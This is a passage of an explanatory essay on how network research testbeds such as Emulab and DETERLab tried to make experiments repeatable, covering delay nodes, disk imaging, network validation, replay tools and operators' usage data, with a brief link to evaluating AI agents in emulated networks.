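# Reproducibility lessons from Emulab, DETERLab and other network research testbeds, and what they suggest for testing AI agents

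## Shared testbeds and what it means to repeat an experiment

A network testbed is a pool of computers and switches that researchers share and configure remotely into experimental networks. A user describes the network she needs, software assembles it from real machines in a few minutes, and the machines return to the pool when she has finished. A group at the University of Utah started Emulab, the best-known network testbed, in 1999 and opened it to outside users in October 2000. The University of Southern California and its partners brought DETERLab into service in 2004. It runs on the same software as Emulab and serves security research, including experiments with live worms.

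Part of the appeal of shared testbeds was that researchers could repeat experiments. A researcher who describes her network in a file can rebuild it the next week or give the file to a stranger. How well this lets either of them repeat the experiment depends on what the file leaves out and what counts as repeating it.

### Simulators, live networks and emulation

Networking researchers had long divided their work between simulators and live networks. White, Lepreau and colleagues (2002) described the drawbacks of each in their paper on Emulab, *An Integrated Experimental Environment for Distributed Systems and Networks*.

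A simulation is a program that models a network's behaviour without running the real software. The researcher controls everything in it and can run it again at will. It is also easy to enlarge, since one computer can simulate hundreds of others. But the results cannot include effects that the model omits, and these are often low-level, such as the way a heavily loaded machine slows down as it services interrupts from its network card.

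White and colleagues found a good example when they compared the widely used simulator ns with real operating systems. They dropped a single packet from a stream sent with TCP, the protocol that resends lost data on the Internet. A TCP receiver repeats its last acknowledgement when it notices a gap, and after three repeats the sender is supposed to resend the missing packet at once. The simulated sender did so, as did a machine running FreeBSD 4.5. A machine running FreeBSD 4.3 waited until a timer expired, and its throughput fell badly. The cause was an uninitialised variable in the FreeBSD code, a mistake that a model of the TCP protocol would not contain.

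Live networks contain every such mistake, but a researcher who uses them gives up control. She cannot alter the routers in the middle of the Internet, and usually she cannot even monitor them. The same conditions will not recur either. *Design, Deployment, and Use of the DETER Testbed* (Benzel, Braden and colleagues, August 2007) lists what keeps changing: the topology, the available bandwidth, the software versions, ordinary users' traffic and the attacks already in progress. It concludes that nobody could truly repeat a security experiment on the real Internet, even if it were prudent to try one there.

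Emulation falls between the two. It runs real operating systems and applications on a network whose links, hosts or hardware are partly imitated. For example, a machine on the path can imitate a long or slow link by delaying packets, dropping some of them and capping the rate. Researchers were doing this well before Emulab. White and colleagues mention 12 workstations at the University of Southern California that were used in 1994 to study a variant of TCP, and they count this among the earliest and largest efforts. Most such set-ups served a single project, though, and had to be configured by hand. Emulab automated the wiring and let projects share the machines.

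### Emulab in 2002

By the time of the 2002 paper, the Utah site had 168 PCs. (The paper calls the whole system Netbed, a name later dropped.) Each PC had five 100-megabit-per-second network interfaces. One connected to a separate control network for user logins and the testbed software's commands, and the other four were free for experiments. This kept a researcher's login session from adding packets to the link she was measuring.

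All the cables ran to a few large switches. To connect two PCs, the software configured the switches to place their interfaces in a VLAN, a group of ports that exchange traffic only with one another. The software could build nearly any layout this way without anyone moving a cable. When a user asked for a link with a given delay, loss rate or bandwidth, the software placed another PC on that link as a delay node. The delay node ran Dummynet, a traffic-shaping program, and forwarded packets without being visible to the computers at either end.

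Sharing made the arrangement affordable. White and colleagues estimated from a year of logs that Utah would have needed 1,064 PCs to give the same service if idle experiments had kept their machines. They also found that a student with considerable Linux experience, who had rehearsed the task, took three and a quarter hours to set up a six-machine network by hand, while Emulab took under three minutes.

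### One experiment from script to release

The 2002 paper includes a sample script that connects a source, a router and a destination in a row. The first link runs at 10 megabits per second with no added delay, and the second at 1.5 megabits per second with a delay of 20 milliseconds. One line of the script places the destination at a remote site on the live Internet; without it, all three machines are in Utah. A researcher whose project the staff had approved would submit this file through a web page. The file uses the ns simulator's format, so it also runs as a simulation.

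Emulab's software reads the script, stores the layout in a database and looks for free machines that fit it. This search is hard in general, because an experiment's traffic must not exceed the limited capacity between switches. The software uses a randomised search that tries to keep each experiment on as few switches as possible, which took less than five seconds for most requests. It also reserves the PCs that will act as delay nodes.

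Each PC should then start from a clean disk image, a complete copy of an operating system and its files. The testbed kept a default image with FreeBSD and Linux ready on idle machines. A researcher with a modified operating system could supply her own image, which took 88 seconds to load on one machine and at most 117 seconds on 80 machines at once. The PCs then rebooted and fetched their names, addresses, routes and user accounts from the central database. The whole process took 135 seconds for one machine with the default image, plus about 3.4 seconds for each additional machine.

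The researcher can now log in with full administrator rights and start her traffic. She can also write events into the script, such as cutting a link 10.5 seconds after the start, and a batch system can run the experiment unattended under a long series of settings. One early group used it to run 420 tests of a file system in 30 hours.

When she releases the machines, Emulab keeps only the description of the network, and she loses any changes on the local disks that she hasn't saved as an image. If she brings the experiment back later, Emulab rebuilds it with the same machine names but probably on different PCs, because it treats machines with the same properties and connections as interchangeable.

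Two details in the paper complicate that idea. When a project released machines and soon asked for more, Emulab could give it the same ones without reloading their disks, so state left over from one run might carry over to the next. White and colleagues call this rare. The PCs also differed in speed. Forty of them finished the first stage of booting in 20 seconds, while the more common type needed 55, and the Utah group left the fast ones out of its timing tests to keep the figures consistent.

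### PlanetLab, DETERLab and CloudLab

PlanetLab began because networking and distributed-systems researchers lacked a realistic platform of their own. Larry Peterson of Princeton, one of its founders, recalled in Systems Approach's *It's Been a Fun Ride* (2020) a 2001 meeting where some of the Internet's leading researchers tried to work out how to persuade the router manufacturer Cisco to treat a single bit differently. In March 2002 about 30 researchers from the two fields, some from Utah, agreed to pool servers at many universities, and the first machines came online that summer. PlanetLab ran on the live Internet, which made experiments realistic but unpredictable. According to its archived website, more than 9,000 researchers used it, and at its peak it had 1,353 machines at 717 sites in 48 countries. The American operation closed in 2020. PlanetLab Europe carried on, and in April 2026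 it announced that its platform had moved to a new version.

DETERLab's builders took the Emulab software from Utah, added firewalls and other containment measures to keep attack traffic and malicious code from reaching outside systems, and had the testbed running by March 2004. In 2007 it had roughly 300 machines, split between the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute (USC-ISI) and the University of California at Berkeley. USC-ISI counts 389 research project teams and 1,042 researchers among DETERLab's users over two decades. Teachers also used it in 230 classes that reached more than 20,000 students. The institute is now building a successor named SPHERE.

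In 2014, the Emulab group at Utah and partner universities introduced CloudLab, a testbed for cloud computing research. By then, dozens of other institutions were running their own copies of the Emulab software, some open to the public and others private.

### Repeatable, reproducible, replicable

The terms repeatability, reproducibility and replicability have caused a good deal of confusion in computing. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the field's largest professional society and a major publisher, had to define them because it awards badges to papers whose results others have checked. ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* (2020) defines a measurement as repeatable when the same team can obtain it, to a stated precision, with the same procedure and equipment over several trials. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) gives the current wording for the other two terms.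 A result is reproduced when a different team obtains it with the same experimental set-up, which in computing means the original authors' artifacts (the code, data, images and scripts released with a study). It is replicated when a different team obtains it with a set-up developed completely independently.

Suppose the researcher reports how fast data crossed the three-computer network. Her figure is repeatable if she gets it again when she reruns the experiment on different days. Another group reproduces it by running her script and disk image, and replicates it by writing its own software and measuring on its own equipment.

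Until 2020, ACM used the last two terms the other way round. The standards body NISO recommended that it match other sciences, and ACM swapped the definitions for badges issued from mid-May that year. It updated the catalogue pages of older papers but not the papers themselves, so a 2018 paper may carry a "replicated" badge for results that would now be labelled "reproduced". Even ACM's page for the superseded version now has the old headings above the new definitions. Anyone reading testbed papers from before 2020 has to check which usage each paper follows.

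None of the three definitions requires identical numbers. For its badges, ACM asks that results agree within a tolerance suited to the type of experiment, and that any differences not change the paper's main claims. Applying these criteria takes a lot of judgement.

A shared testbed makes reproduction much easier, because another researcher can have the same script running on the same pool of machines within the hour. It does little for replication. If two teams both rely on Emulab's delay nodes, an error in those nodes will appear in both sets of results, and their agreement will not expose it. Such an error is a platform side effect, meaning behaviour that comes from the testbed rather than the system under study.

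### Fidelity

Fidelity is how closely the experimental network behaves like the real one in the ways that matter to the result. Benzel and colleagues break it down into the number of machines, the realism of routers and end systems, the variety of hardware and software, and the mix of link speeds and delays. A testbed can do well on one of these and poorly on another.

White and colleagues tested the delay nodes. On a link set to 5 milliseconds each way, large packets took 11.19 milliseconds to make a round trip instead of 10, an error of nearly 12 percent, because the delay node adds time of its own. At 300 milliseconds the error was 0.15 percent. Subtracting the fixed overhead brought even the short link to within half a percent. Two PCs exchanged 55,000 small packets per second when connected directly and 37,000 with a delay node between them. The delay node would therefore have little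 effect on an experiment on transatlantic file transfer, but it might determine the results of one that floods a short link with tiny packets.

Five automated players of a game derived from DOOM also exchanged messages on both kinds of network, first between live Internet sites and then in an emulation with the same link settings. The game aimed for 30 steps per second. When all the links were fast, it reached 29 on the live network and 28 in emulation. When some were slow, it reached 21 on both. The number of retransmitted packets matched when all the links were fast, but when some were slow it was 2.8 in emulation and 1.7 on the live network. These counts are small and there were only a few runs of each, so the gap may be chance. Still, a close match on one measure does not guarantee a match on another.

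Better delay nodes improve both fidelity and repeatability. Elsewhere the two goals conflict, because much of what a realistic testbed has to reproduce keeps changing. A researcher who fixes the background traffic and software versions to make runs repeatable gets a network that resembles, at best, the Internet on one particular day. The DETER team had a similar problem when it chose an old, well-known worm for a trial with live malicious code. Recent changes to FreeBSD had left the worm unable to spread. Outdated software would have let the team observe the worm's original behavior, but it would have been less useful for learning about current systems.

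Hardware involves similar trade-offs. DETER's ordinary PCs could act as routers, and researchers could reprogram them freely. Benzel and colleagues accepted that this sacrificed fidelity, and they added a few commercial routers to regain some. An experiment that depends on those routers is harder for another laboratory to replicate. Some users needed far more computers than the testbed had, so it ran several virtual machines on each PC, which allowed larger experiments but introduced side effects.

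These questions arise again with AI agents, which are language models that issue commands in a loop and act on the results. Developers and government bodies now place agents in emulated networks, score how much of an intrusion each one completes, and use the scores to decide whether to release a model and under what restrictions. Agents also behave less consistently than the software tested earlier. In the Utah group's test with one dropped packet, FreeBSD 4.5 averaged 50,232 bytes per second over ten runs, with a standard deviation of about 4. An agent that starts ten times from an identical network can choose different commands each time, so some of the variation in its scores will come from the agent and some from the network, and a single run cannot show how much comes from each.

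## Design papers: how Emulab and DETERLab tried to make experiments repeatable

Emulab's builders tried to keep the network's share of that variation small. In their design papers, they and DETERLab's builders explain how each mechanism works, often with timings or a worked example. Builders can easily show that a mechanism works, but they say much less about outside researchers' experience of using it, and in these papers they do not test whether a stranger who reran a published study on the testbed got the published result.

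### Dedicated machines and clean disks

On a shared computer, somebody else's program can take processor time or disk bandwidth in the middle of a measurement. PlanetLab's users lived with this. Ricci and colleagues (2007), in *The Flexlab Approach to Realistic Evaluation of Networked Systems*, describe testbeds of its kind as typically overloaded, so that a program runs in conditions unlike those it would normally meet. Emulab at first avoided the problem by the most expensive method available: it gave every computer in the requested network its own PC and every link its own switched Ethernet connection. (It later let users pack several virtual nodes onto one PC if they could accept lower fidelity.)

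Experiments still shared some resources. The Utah switches had only 2 gigabits per second of capacity between them, and a single experiment could in theory claim much of it. Strict reservations would have let large experiments lock others out, so the software allocated more capacity than existed and monitored the links for heavy use. As of 2002 it had never found any. All the machines also stored files on a central server, so a program that wrote its results there during a measurement could run slower when other users kept the server busy.

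Changes left by a PC's previous user are another source of variation. Emulab's users have full administrator rights, so one of them may have changed the kernel or left a program running. Reloading the whole disk from a stored image removes those changes, but people will only do it every time if it is fast. Frisbee, the group's tool for this, sends one copy of the image over the network to many machines at once. *Fast, Scalable Disk Imaging with Frisbee* (Hibler, Stoller and colleagues, 2003) reports tests in which it wrote a total of 50 gigabytes to 80 disks in 34 seconds. The slides for Hibler and colleagues' talk give the same 34 seconds for a single machine, and 30 minutes for an earlier, straightforward implementation.

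After loading, every PC has to restart. Emulab first sends an ordinary reboot command. If a machine doesn't respond, Emulab sends a network packet that forces a restart, and as a last resort it cuts the power. If the machine still doesn't come up, Emulab tries once more before abandoning the whole request. This is irritating for the user, but it keeps her from unknowingly starting an 80-machine experiment with 79 machines.

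A disk image fixes the files but not the hardware, so two PCs of the same model, loaded with the same image, can still run at different speeds. Facilities also have to keep the image. If they delete an old one to save space, anyone who wants to rerun the experiment must rebuild the operating system from whatever the experiment's paper says about it. By the time Lin, Hibler and colleagues wrote *Using Deduplicating Storage for Efficient Disk Image Deployment*, large facilities were managing thousands of images or more, and the Utah group built a storage service that deduplicates the data that similar images share.

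### Topology files and scheduled events

Describing a network in a file avoids the mistakes of manual configuration, such as a cable in the wrong port or a forgotten bandwidth limit. Machine names and addresses also stay the same, so a script that sends traffic to "router" will still work on different PCs.

DETERLab uses the same file format, and its documentation shows how to set a 5 percent loss rate on a particular link. It also describes a common convention of putting settings, such as the number of clients and the delay of a link, at the top of the file. Another researcher can see which values the author used and change one without searching the rest of the file.

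Anything the file does not specify can still vary. If it names no operating system, the user gets the testbed's default, which may have changed since the original experiment. A file written for the ns simulator may also run as a slightly different experiment on Emulab, which supports only the parts of the ns language that describe a network's layout and traffic. Emulab prints a warning for any other command and continues.

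Scheduled events reduce the variation that comes from running commands by hand. If a researcher starts a server in one window and a client in another, the interval between them will differ from run to run. In Emulab she can write both commands into the experiment file instead. An event can start a program and either move on at once or wait for the program to finish before the next event begins. Other events can change a link or start a traffic generator at a set time. A running program can also trigger an event, which helps when the length of a step isn't known in advance.

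The commands then arrive in the same order each time, though not at identical moments. Emulab sends events as messages over its network, and each computer's operating system may not handle a message immediately. The programs that events start may also behave differently, for example if they use random numbers without a fixed seed. Events are optional, and some users logged in and worked by hand instead.

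### Delay nodes

A delay node replaces the changing conditions of a real Internet path with settings that the researcher chooses and that don't vary with the time of day. When a packet arrives on one of the node's network interfaces, Dummynet drops it or keeps it according to the loss rate. Dummynet puts each packet it keeps in a queue that empties at the requested bandwidth, holds the packet for the requested delay and sends it out of the other interface.

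Dummynet drops packets at random, so a link with a 5 percent loss rate loses about one packet in 20, but not the same ones in each run. This can matter a good deal, because the effect of a lost packet depends on where in the transfer it falls. A researcher can repeat the loss rate, but she needs several runs to learn how much her result depends on which packets were lost.

Fixed settings also make the emulated network steadier than the real Internet usually is. The Utah group tried to address this with Flexlab, described by Ricci and colleagues. Flexlab pairs each Emulab machine with a PlanetLab machine at a real site, continually sends traffic between the PlanetLab machines, builds a model of the network from its measurements, and adjusts Emulab's links to match. An experiment can then run on dedicated PCs under conditions taken from the live network. But the live network changes, so to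 repeat the experiment under the same conditions, a researcher would have to save the sequence of link settings and play it back.

### Checking the network that was built

All this depends on Emulab building the network that the user asked for. In *Automatic Online Validation of Network Configuration in the Emulab Network Testbed*, Anderson, Hibler and colleagues (2006) reported that Emulab relied on 500,000 lines of constantly changing code and 3,000 separate hardware components, and that users had run more than 18,000 experiments in the previous year. They had found normal software testing insufficient.

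Emulab's Linktest program checks each experiment's network end to end while the testbed is setting it up. It sends traffic between the machines and compares the measured delay, loss and other link properties with what the user requested. Anderson and colleagues required that Linktest share no code path with the rest of Emulab. If the software that reads the topology file mistook a delay of 20 milliseconds for 2, Emulab would configure a 2-millisecond link, and a checker that relied on the same software would check for 2 milliseconds and report success.

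Linktest catches set-up errors that a user might otherwise publish as findings, but it checks only at one moment, so it will miss a switch port that starts dropping packets an hour later. It will also miss a PC's slow disk, because it tests only links. Emulab's developers later noted in their code repository that on a network spread over several sites, Linktest could check the links within each site but not those between sites.

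### Why the Utah group aimed at replay

By October 2006 Emulab, the Utah testbed, had over 1,500 users from more than 225 institutions. It could give them a clean, checked network within minutes, but it offered little help after that. *Integrated Scientific Workflow Management for the Emulab Network Testbed* (Eide, Stoller and colleagues, 2006) argued that managing experiments and their results had become difficult enough to hinder good systems research. *An Experimentation Workbench for Replayable Networking Research* (Eide, Stoller and Lepreau, 2007) presented a prototype meant to help.

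The design papers start from the premise that repeating someone's research takes the raw data as well as the final figures, procedures detailed enough to follow, the software itself, and a laboratory. A public data set alone lets others redo the analysis but not the data collection. Software for managing scientific workflows, already common in other fields, could record and automate the steps, but researchers still had to find their own equipment. A testbed has the equipment, so it can store an experiment together with the means of running it.

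The paper calls research of this kind replayable, meaning that people can execute an activity again, unchanged or modified, and compare the new results with the old ones. Modification matters because someone who doubts a result will probably want to run the experiment once unchanged and then again with a slower link or twice as many clients. Exact repetition would also have been a poor goal for a system that may supply different PCs each time and that lets experiments include live PlanetLab sites.

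Eide and colleagues hoped to make it easier for researchers to reproduce their own results. They quote Vern Paxson, an authority on Internet measurement, who wrote that people returning to their studies after a long break often cannot reproduce the original findings precisely, because they have "lost the rich mental context" of the earlier work.

In ACM's terms, a replay can test whether a result is repeatable or reproducible, but not whether it is replicable, because it uses the original scripts and testbed.

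### Templates, runs and records

Emulab originally treated an experiment as a single object that represented both the description of a network and the machines assigned to it. Eide and colleagues found that this caused problems in practice. A user could not run two copies of one experiment at the same time. Emulab could not express that 20 experiments with different delays belonged to one study, or that one afternoon's session contained ten separate trials. The stored experiment included the topology file but not the programs, input data and settings used with it, and users had to collect the results themselves. Emulab also kept no history, so modifying an experiment overwrote it, and users had to undo the changes by hand to go back.

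The workbench splits that object into several parts. A researcher with a three-machine network would first make a template, which holds the topology file and everything else the study needs. The workbench creates a directory for it, and she copies in her scripts, programs and input files. She might also declare the delay on one link as a parameter, with a default of 20 milliseconds.

Nobody can change a template once it exists. When the researcher saves an edited version, the workbench creates a new template and records which one it came from. Over months the versions form a tree, and she can click on any of them to see what she was doing at the time.

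To use the template, she enters a delay in a web form. The testbed assigns machines and gives them a fresh copy of her files, so two copies of the experiment running at the same time cannot alter each other's files. The paper calls this live network a template instance, and it exists only as long as she needs it. Inside it, the workbench starts a run and triggers any scheduled events. She can end the run, choose another delay and start a second run without waiting for the machines to restart.

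The workbench also supports people who prefer to type. If they put "template_record" in front of a command, the workbench runs it and saves it as an event for later. They can stop the clock while they think, which keeps long pauses out of the replay.

When a run ends, the workbench saves a record containing the parameter values, the logs from Emulab's own programs, the commands the experimenter recorded, a copy of the database that the workbench supplies for each instance, and any files the experimenter placed in a special archive directory. Like the template, the record cannot change afterwards. A "Replay" button on the record's web page builds a new instance with the original topology file, input files and parameter values, and the replay produces its own record.

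The paper likens a record to an aircraft's flight recorder, but in 2007 that was still an ambition. The prototype captured only part of what happened, and a file was lost if the researcher forgot to place it in the archive directory. The list of contents also omits which PCs the run used, so two records might differ because one run had slower machines, and the list wouldn't show this.

Repeating a run means starting again from a defined state, but the workbench did not reload the disks between runs of an instance. It restarted its own control programs and the event clock, and it could empty the logs and the database if asked. Other changes that a run made to a machine would remain for the next run. Ten quick runs in one instance are convenient, but they may be less independent than ten runs on freshly loaded machines.

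### What the first users found

In late 2006 several members of the Utah group used the prototype in their own research for about a month. Eide and colleagues describe them as experienced users and developers of the testbed who were not directly involved in designing the workbench, but the acknowledgements credit two of the six case-study participants with significant contributions to the workbench's design and user interface.

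The developers of Flexlab were the first to use the workbench. Before that, they edited a topology file by hand for each experiment, ran one script to start a trial and another to stop it, and documented and archived the results by hand or not at all. They turned the topology file into a template and the scripts' options into parameters, and the workbench then started and stopped trials and archived the output. They used the workbench to manage and review data from dozens of experiments while preparing a paper.

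The developers eventually reported a benefit, but said the prototype was fragile early on, which sometimes made it slower and more painful to use than their old system. It also didn't work with their existing version-control software. They said their old scripts had already done much of the same organising. Eide and colleagues take this as evidence that serious projects need such facilities. That seems fair, but it also suggests that a disciplined team could manage without the workbench.

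Although the paper is about replay, the Flexlab developers were not using the feature that replays a run from an earlier record. The study shows that researchers could organise and archive ongoing work with the prototype, but it offers little evidence on whether an archived experiment would give a comparable result if rerun.

One of the same developers then compared the file-sharing program BitTorrent on Flexlab and on PlanetLab. His templates distributed the software, ran it, combined the log files into a report and drew the graphs. He could later reload the database from a completed run for further analysis. This study strained the prototype most. PlanetLab machines became unavailable between runs, which the workbench could not handle. He also wanted to change the whole topology file between runs, but the workbench was designed only for changes to parameter values. The builders quickly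 added support for both but conceded that they would have to revisit the underlying questions.

In the remaining study, a researcher examined a large demonstration he had written earlier that year, which imitates a data centre with two clusters of servers, many kinds of client connection and heat sensors that can shut a cluster down. He used the workbench to study the program that shares clients between the clusters. The workbench measured each cluster's incoming bandwidth every second and stored the figures in the instance's database, and a statistics script plotted them automatically. One version of the program balanced the load more evenly than the other. He called the workbench extremely useful, chiefly because he could change settings between runs without rebuilding the network and could analyse data as it came in.

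All the participants belonged to the builders' own research group, and the paper reports their impressions but doesn't measure how long the work took with and without the tool. Nobody outside the group received a template and tried to replay it, which would have been the natural test of the claim that the workbench helps people build on others' work.

The complaints are probably the most useful part of the paper for anyone designing a similar tool. One was that the workbench was slow. It collected data from every machine at the end of a run and made the user wait while it saved the record, and the version-control system that stored the data could be too slow with large data sets. Eide and colleagues planned to collect data in the background, using file snapshots to keep a new run from changing the previous run's files.

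Users also kept asking to delete things. The builders had meant to keep every template and record forever, and there was plenty of disk space. But people did not want to look at their old junk, and they disliked the thought that others might always be able to see their mistakes. Eide and colleagues accepted that they would have to offer deletion, from hiding an item to erasing it, even though they thought the records of failed experiments could be valuable. Erasing those records makes a study harder to check, because a reader who sees one successful run would judge it differently if she knew that 15 others had failed.

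The Flexlab developers were also unsure whether a new run began with the files and database left by the last one or started afresh. Eide and colleagues traced this confusion, and the trouble with vanishing PlanetLab machines, to a difference between their workbench and earlier software for managing experiments. The earlier software tracked work in a fixed laboratory. The workbench also had to manage the laboratory itself, whose machines could fail or change during an experiment, and its model did not yet describe how the work and the laboratory should interact.

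### Freezing a whole network

The workbench preserved files and settings but not experiments in progress, which Emulab's users often lost. Burtsev, Radhakrishnan and colleagues reported in *Real Time-Sharing in Emulab through Preemption and Stateful Swapout* that demand for the testbed's roughly 350 PCs far exceeded supply. Staff could ask people to release idle machines, but someone whose program had been running for three days had good reason to refuse, because they would lose its progress.

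*Time-travel in Closed Distributed Systems* (Burtsev, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, November 2006) announced a plan to let Emulab users save the full running state of an experiment when they left for the night and resume it when they came back. The longer-term aim was "time travel", which would let a researcher return to an earlier point in an experiment. *Transparent Checkpoints of Closed Distributed Systems in Emulab* (Burtsev, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2009) described a working version. It explained that Emulab gave researchers wide control over an experiment's starting conditions but relatively little over its execution, because its designers had sometimes favoured realism over control.

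Virtual machine software can already stop a single operating system, save its memory and resume it later. Doing this to a whole network without disturbing it is harder. If a client stops a tenth of a second before its server, the server keeps sending data, receives no acknowledgements and responds as if the network had failed. If they stop together and resume nine hours later, their clocks show that every pending timer ran out long ago, and both start resending packets. In either case, the experiment would contain a network fault caused entirely by the testbed.

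Burtsev and colleagues ran each computer in the experiment as a virtual machine and kept the clocks of the underlying PCs synchronised. The system tells all the machines to stop at an agreed moment shortly ahead, because an order to stop at once would reach some before others. Inside each virtual machine, a "temporal firewall" halts the programs, the clock and all of the operating system except the part needed to save the machine's state. When the machine resumes, its clock continues from where it stopped, so the software has no sign that time has passed.

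The system also has to save packets in transit between machines. On a long emulated link, most of these packets are waiting inside the delay node, so the system saves that node's queues along with everything else. The method is limited to "closed" systems, as the paper's title indicates, because it can freeze every computer and link in the experiment but not a website outside the testbed.

A saved state is a much more exact starting point than a disk image because it includes programs partway through their work. Two runs resumed from the same saved state may still diverge if messages arrive in a slightly different order. The method also loses some of the realism Emulab was built to provide, because the experiment runs on virtual machines instead of directly on the hardware. This is probably a good tradeoff for someone debugging a distributed program, but someone measuring small differences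 in speed would need to know how much delay the virtual machine software adds.

### Attack-and-defence experiments on DETERLab

Security experiments depend more on the order of events than most performance tests do. A typical one needs ordinary traffic, an attack that begins after the traffic has settled, and a defence that reacts to the attack. If the attack starts too early, the defence may look better or worse than it is.

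DETERLab's developers added an orchestration tool, MAGI, which runs such a sequence from a script. Small control programs on the machines start and stop traffic generators, attack tools and defences. The script can tell them to act at fixed times or to wait for a signal, such as one that all the servers are ready. With fixed times, an attack scheduled for the thirtieth second hits a server that is not yet running if that server takes 40 seconds to start instead of its usual 25. Waiting for a signal prevents this, but the attack then starts at a slightly different time in each run. MAGI fixes the order of the steps, and the researcher has to decide whether the exact timing matters as well.

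A script can also run to the end without producing a valid experiment. In a test of a defence against flooding, for example, half the attacking machines might fail to start. The link would never fill up, the defended server would stay online, and the researcher would conclude that the defence worked. She could get the same result every time she repeated the test. In a 2010 paper, Mirkovic, Benzel and colleagues named better experimental validity as one of the DETER project's main goals, and Terry Benzel's 2011 paper *The Science of Cyber Security Experimentation* develops the idea. Researchers would state the conditions that must hold for the experiment to be valid, such as a minimum load on the attacked link, and the testbed would monitor them while the experiment ran. Linktest, by contrast, checks the network before the experiment begins. But the monitoring would help only if the researcher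 thought of the right conditions, and the 2010 paper mainly described the project's status and research plans.

In 2018, researchers at DETERLab still thought that testbeds recorded too little of what happens in an experiment. A topology file describes the machines and links, but the actions are usually scattered across scripts or remembered by whoever typed the commands. Mirkovic, Bartlett and Blythe proposed a format for recording these actions in *DEW: Distributed Experiment Workflows* (2018).

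A DEW description includes a scenario, which lays out in near-English who does what and in what order. For example, the server starts, then the client sends requests, then the attacker floods the server. Constraints specify what the network must provide, such as the number of clients or the capacity of a link. Bindings connect each action in the scenario to the script or command that carries it out.

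Because the scenario does not depend on particular machines or tools, another researcher can learn what an experiment was meant to do without reading its code. She could also write her own bindings to run the scenario on a different testbed, which would be closer to replication than rerunning the original scripts. But the bindings can also bring back old sources of variation. If one of them downloads the latest version of an attack tool, two laboratories that start from the same description a year apart may run different software.

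## Operators' reports: what running the testbeds taught

Even a well-described experiment is of little use to someone who can't get machines to run it on. The design papers mostly follow one experiment from its file to its results. The testbeds' operators had to serve hundreds of projects at once, replace ageing hardware and answer complaints from strangers, and some later wrote about it. They had logs that no outsider could see, and although they were judging their own decisions, several were blunt about their mistakes.

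### What Emulab's users asked for

Whenever a user creates or changes an experiment, Emulab saves the requested network layout. In *How to Build a Better Testbed*, Hermenier and Ricci (2012) analysed the layouts that users submitted to the Utah site from 2003 to 2011. They excluded requests for a single machine or for machines with no links, layouts that users never tried to run, and the operators' own projects. This left 504,226 layouts from 13,057 experiments.

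The Utah site had grown from 10 PCs to about 600, but it refused half of all requests for 20 machines, about 3 percent of the testbed. Users often had more than 90 percent of the machines in use. The refusal rate counts every attempt, however, so a user who submits the same layout five times and succeeds on the fifth adds four refusals. The share of 20-machine experiments that never ran may therefore be less than half.

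Buying more machines eased the shortage for a while. In June 2005, Utah added 160 PCs, roughly doubling the size of the testbed. Over nearly two years the average experiment grew to almost twice its earlier size, but then the new PCs attracted more users and the average fell again. Another 160 PCs in 2010 let the testbed accept more experiments but did little to ease the shortage.

Most experiments were small. Among those that gave every node its own PC, 80 percent used fewer than 20 PCs. Only 4 percent of requests were for 100 machines or more, but 14 percent of projects made at least one such request. Hermenier and Ricci believe that many projects develop and debug their systems on a few machines to prepare for a few large trials. If they are right, the run that supplies a paper's main result is often the hardest to get machines for again.

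### Which assumptions proved wrong

Utah's operators designed the testbed around guesses about what users would want, and usage records later showed that several were wrong. They gave most PCs four network interfaces for experiments so that nearly any machine could replace any other, but most of the machines users requested needed only one. They also bought large, expensive switches so that a big experiment could fit on one switch and avoid the limited capacity between switches. Hermenier and Ricci replayed the requests for the 160 PCs added in 2005, which were spread over two switches, and found that experiments never reserved more than 1.1 of the 8 gigabits per second available between the switches.

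The operators had kept their old PCs running partly so that researchers could reproduce results others had published using them. Requests for the old models fell almost to zero. This is indirect evidence about reproduction, because someone rerunning an old study might accept any available PC or prefer a newer one. But if many people had wanted to repeat published experiments on the original hardware, the records should show their requests.

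Hermenier and Ricci then simulated other designs that would cost $500,000 each, using 14,873 real requests as the workload. With four interfaces on every PC, the budget covered 130 machines. Giving 60 percent of the machines only two interfaces raised this to 148, and the testbed finished the workload about 11 percent sooner without rejecting any requests. Using small switches raised the number to 186 and cut the time by a further 28.5 percent, but the testbed could no longer run 138 requests, about 1 percent, that included local networks with more than 30 machines. Supporting those requests made the hardware about 28 percent more expensive. Hermenier and Ricci describe the costs as illustrative, since they used a simple model in which every experiment lasted 24 hours.

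This saving would appeal to testbed designers and do most users no harm. But if operators made the change after someone had published a study of a 40-machine local network, nobody could rerun that study on the testbed.

The simulations also showed a weakness in the randomised search that fits experiments onto machines. In one simulation, 57 of the 142 requests it rejected would have fitted. Because the search is randomised, a researcher could submit the same file to the same testbed twice and have it refused once and accepted the other time.

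### What scarcity does to repetition

Suppose a researcher measured her system in March on 20 of the newer PCs and wants to repeat the run in June, but Emulab rejects her request because other projects are using those PCs. She can keep requesting the same model, perhaps for days, or accept any model and risk getting machines that are several years older. She can also shrink the network or pack several virtual machines onto each PC. Only the first option repeats the run in ACM's sense, which requires the same equipment. If she has a paper deadline, she will probably choose one of the others.

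The Utah records suggest that users did adapt in these ways. Delay nodes accounted for 10 to 40 percent of the machines requested in experiments of up to 50 nodes, but the share dropped in larger experiments. Hermenier and Ricci suspect that some users left out the delays to keep their experiments small enough to run, though they note that large experiments also used virtual machines more often, and these can shape traffic without delay nodes. Only 5 percent of experiments ran several virtual machines on one PC, but these experiments made up 31 percent of all the nodes requested. Most users preferred real hardware but switched to virtual machines when they needed larger experiments.

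A researcher who compromises in this way may get a good result, but about a different network. Anyone who tries to reproduce it needs to know which compromises she made, so writing only "we used Emulab" in the paper is not enough.

DETERLab had the same shortage. In 2012, Mirkovic, Shi and Hussain studied its failed allocations and proposed two remedies, both of which pause long-running experiments to free machines for waiting users. They estimated that these would cut failures to 25 percent of the baseline. Pausing is harmless only if the experiment resumes in the state in which it stopped, which the Utah group's checkpoints were meant to ensure.

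### Rebuilding Emulab at Calvin College

Since the Emulab software was public, a researcher who couldn't get machines in Utah could in principle build a copy of the testbed. Laverell's *A Brief Overview of How to Build an Emulab* describes one attempt, at Calvin College in Grand Rapids, Michigan. In 2005, he and two professors at the University of Kentucky won a grant to find out whether a school of Calvin's size and resources could build one. Undergraduates did most of the work.

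A few simple experiments ran well on the first machines. In the spring of 2006, the group reached nine machines, but only two or three would finish loading their disks between experiments. The rest were unusable until someone intervened.

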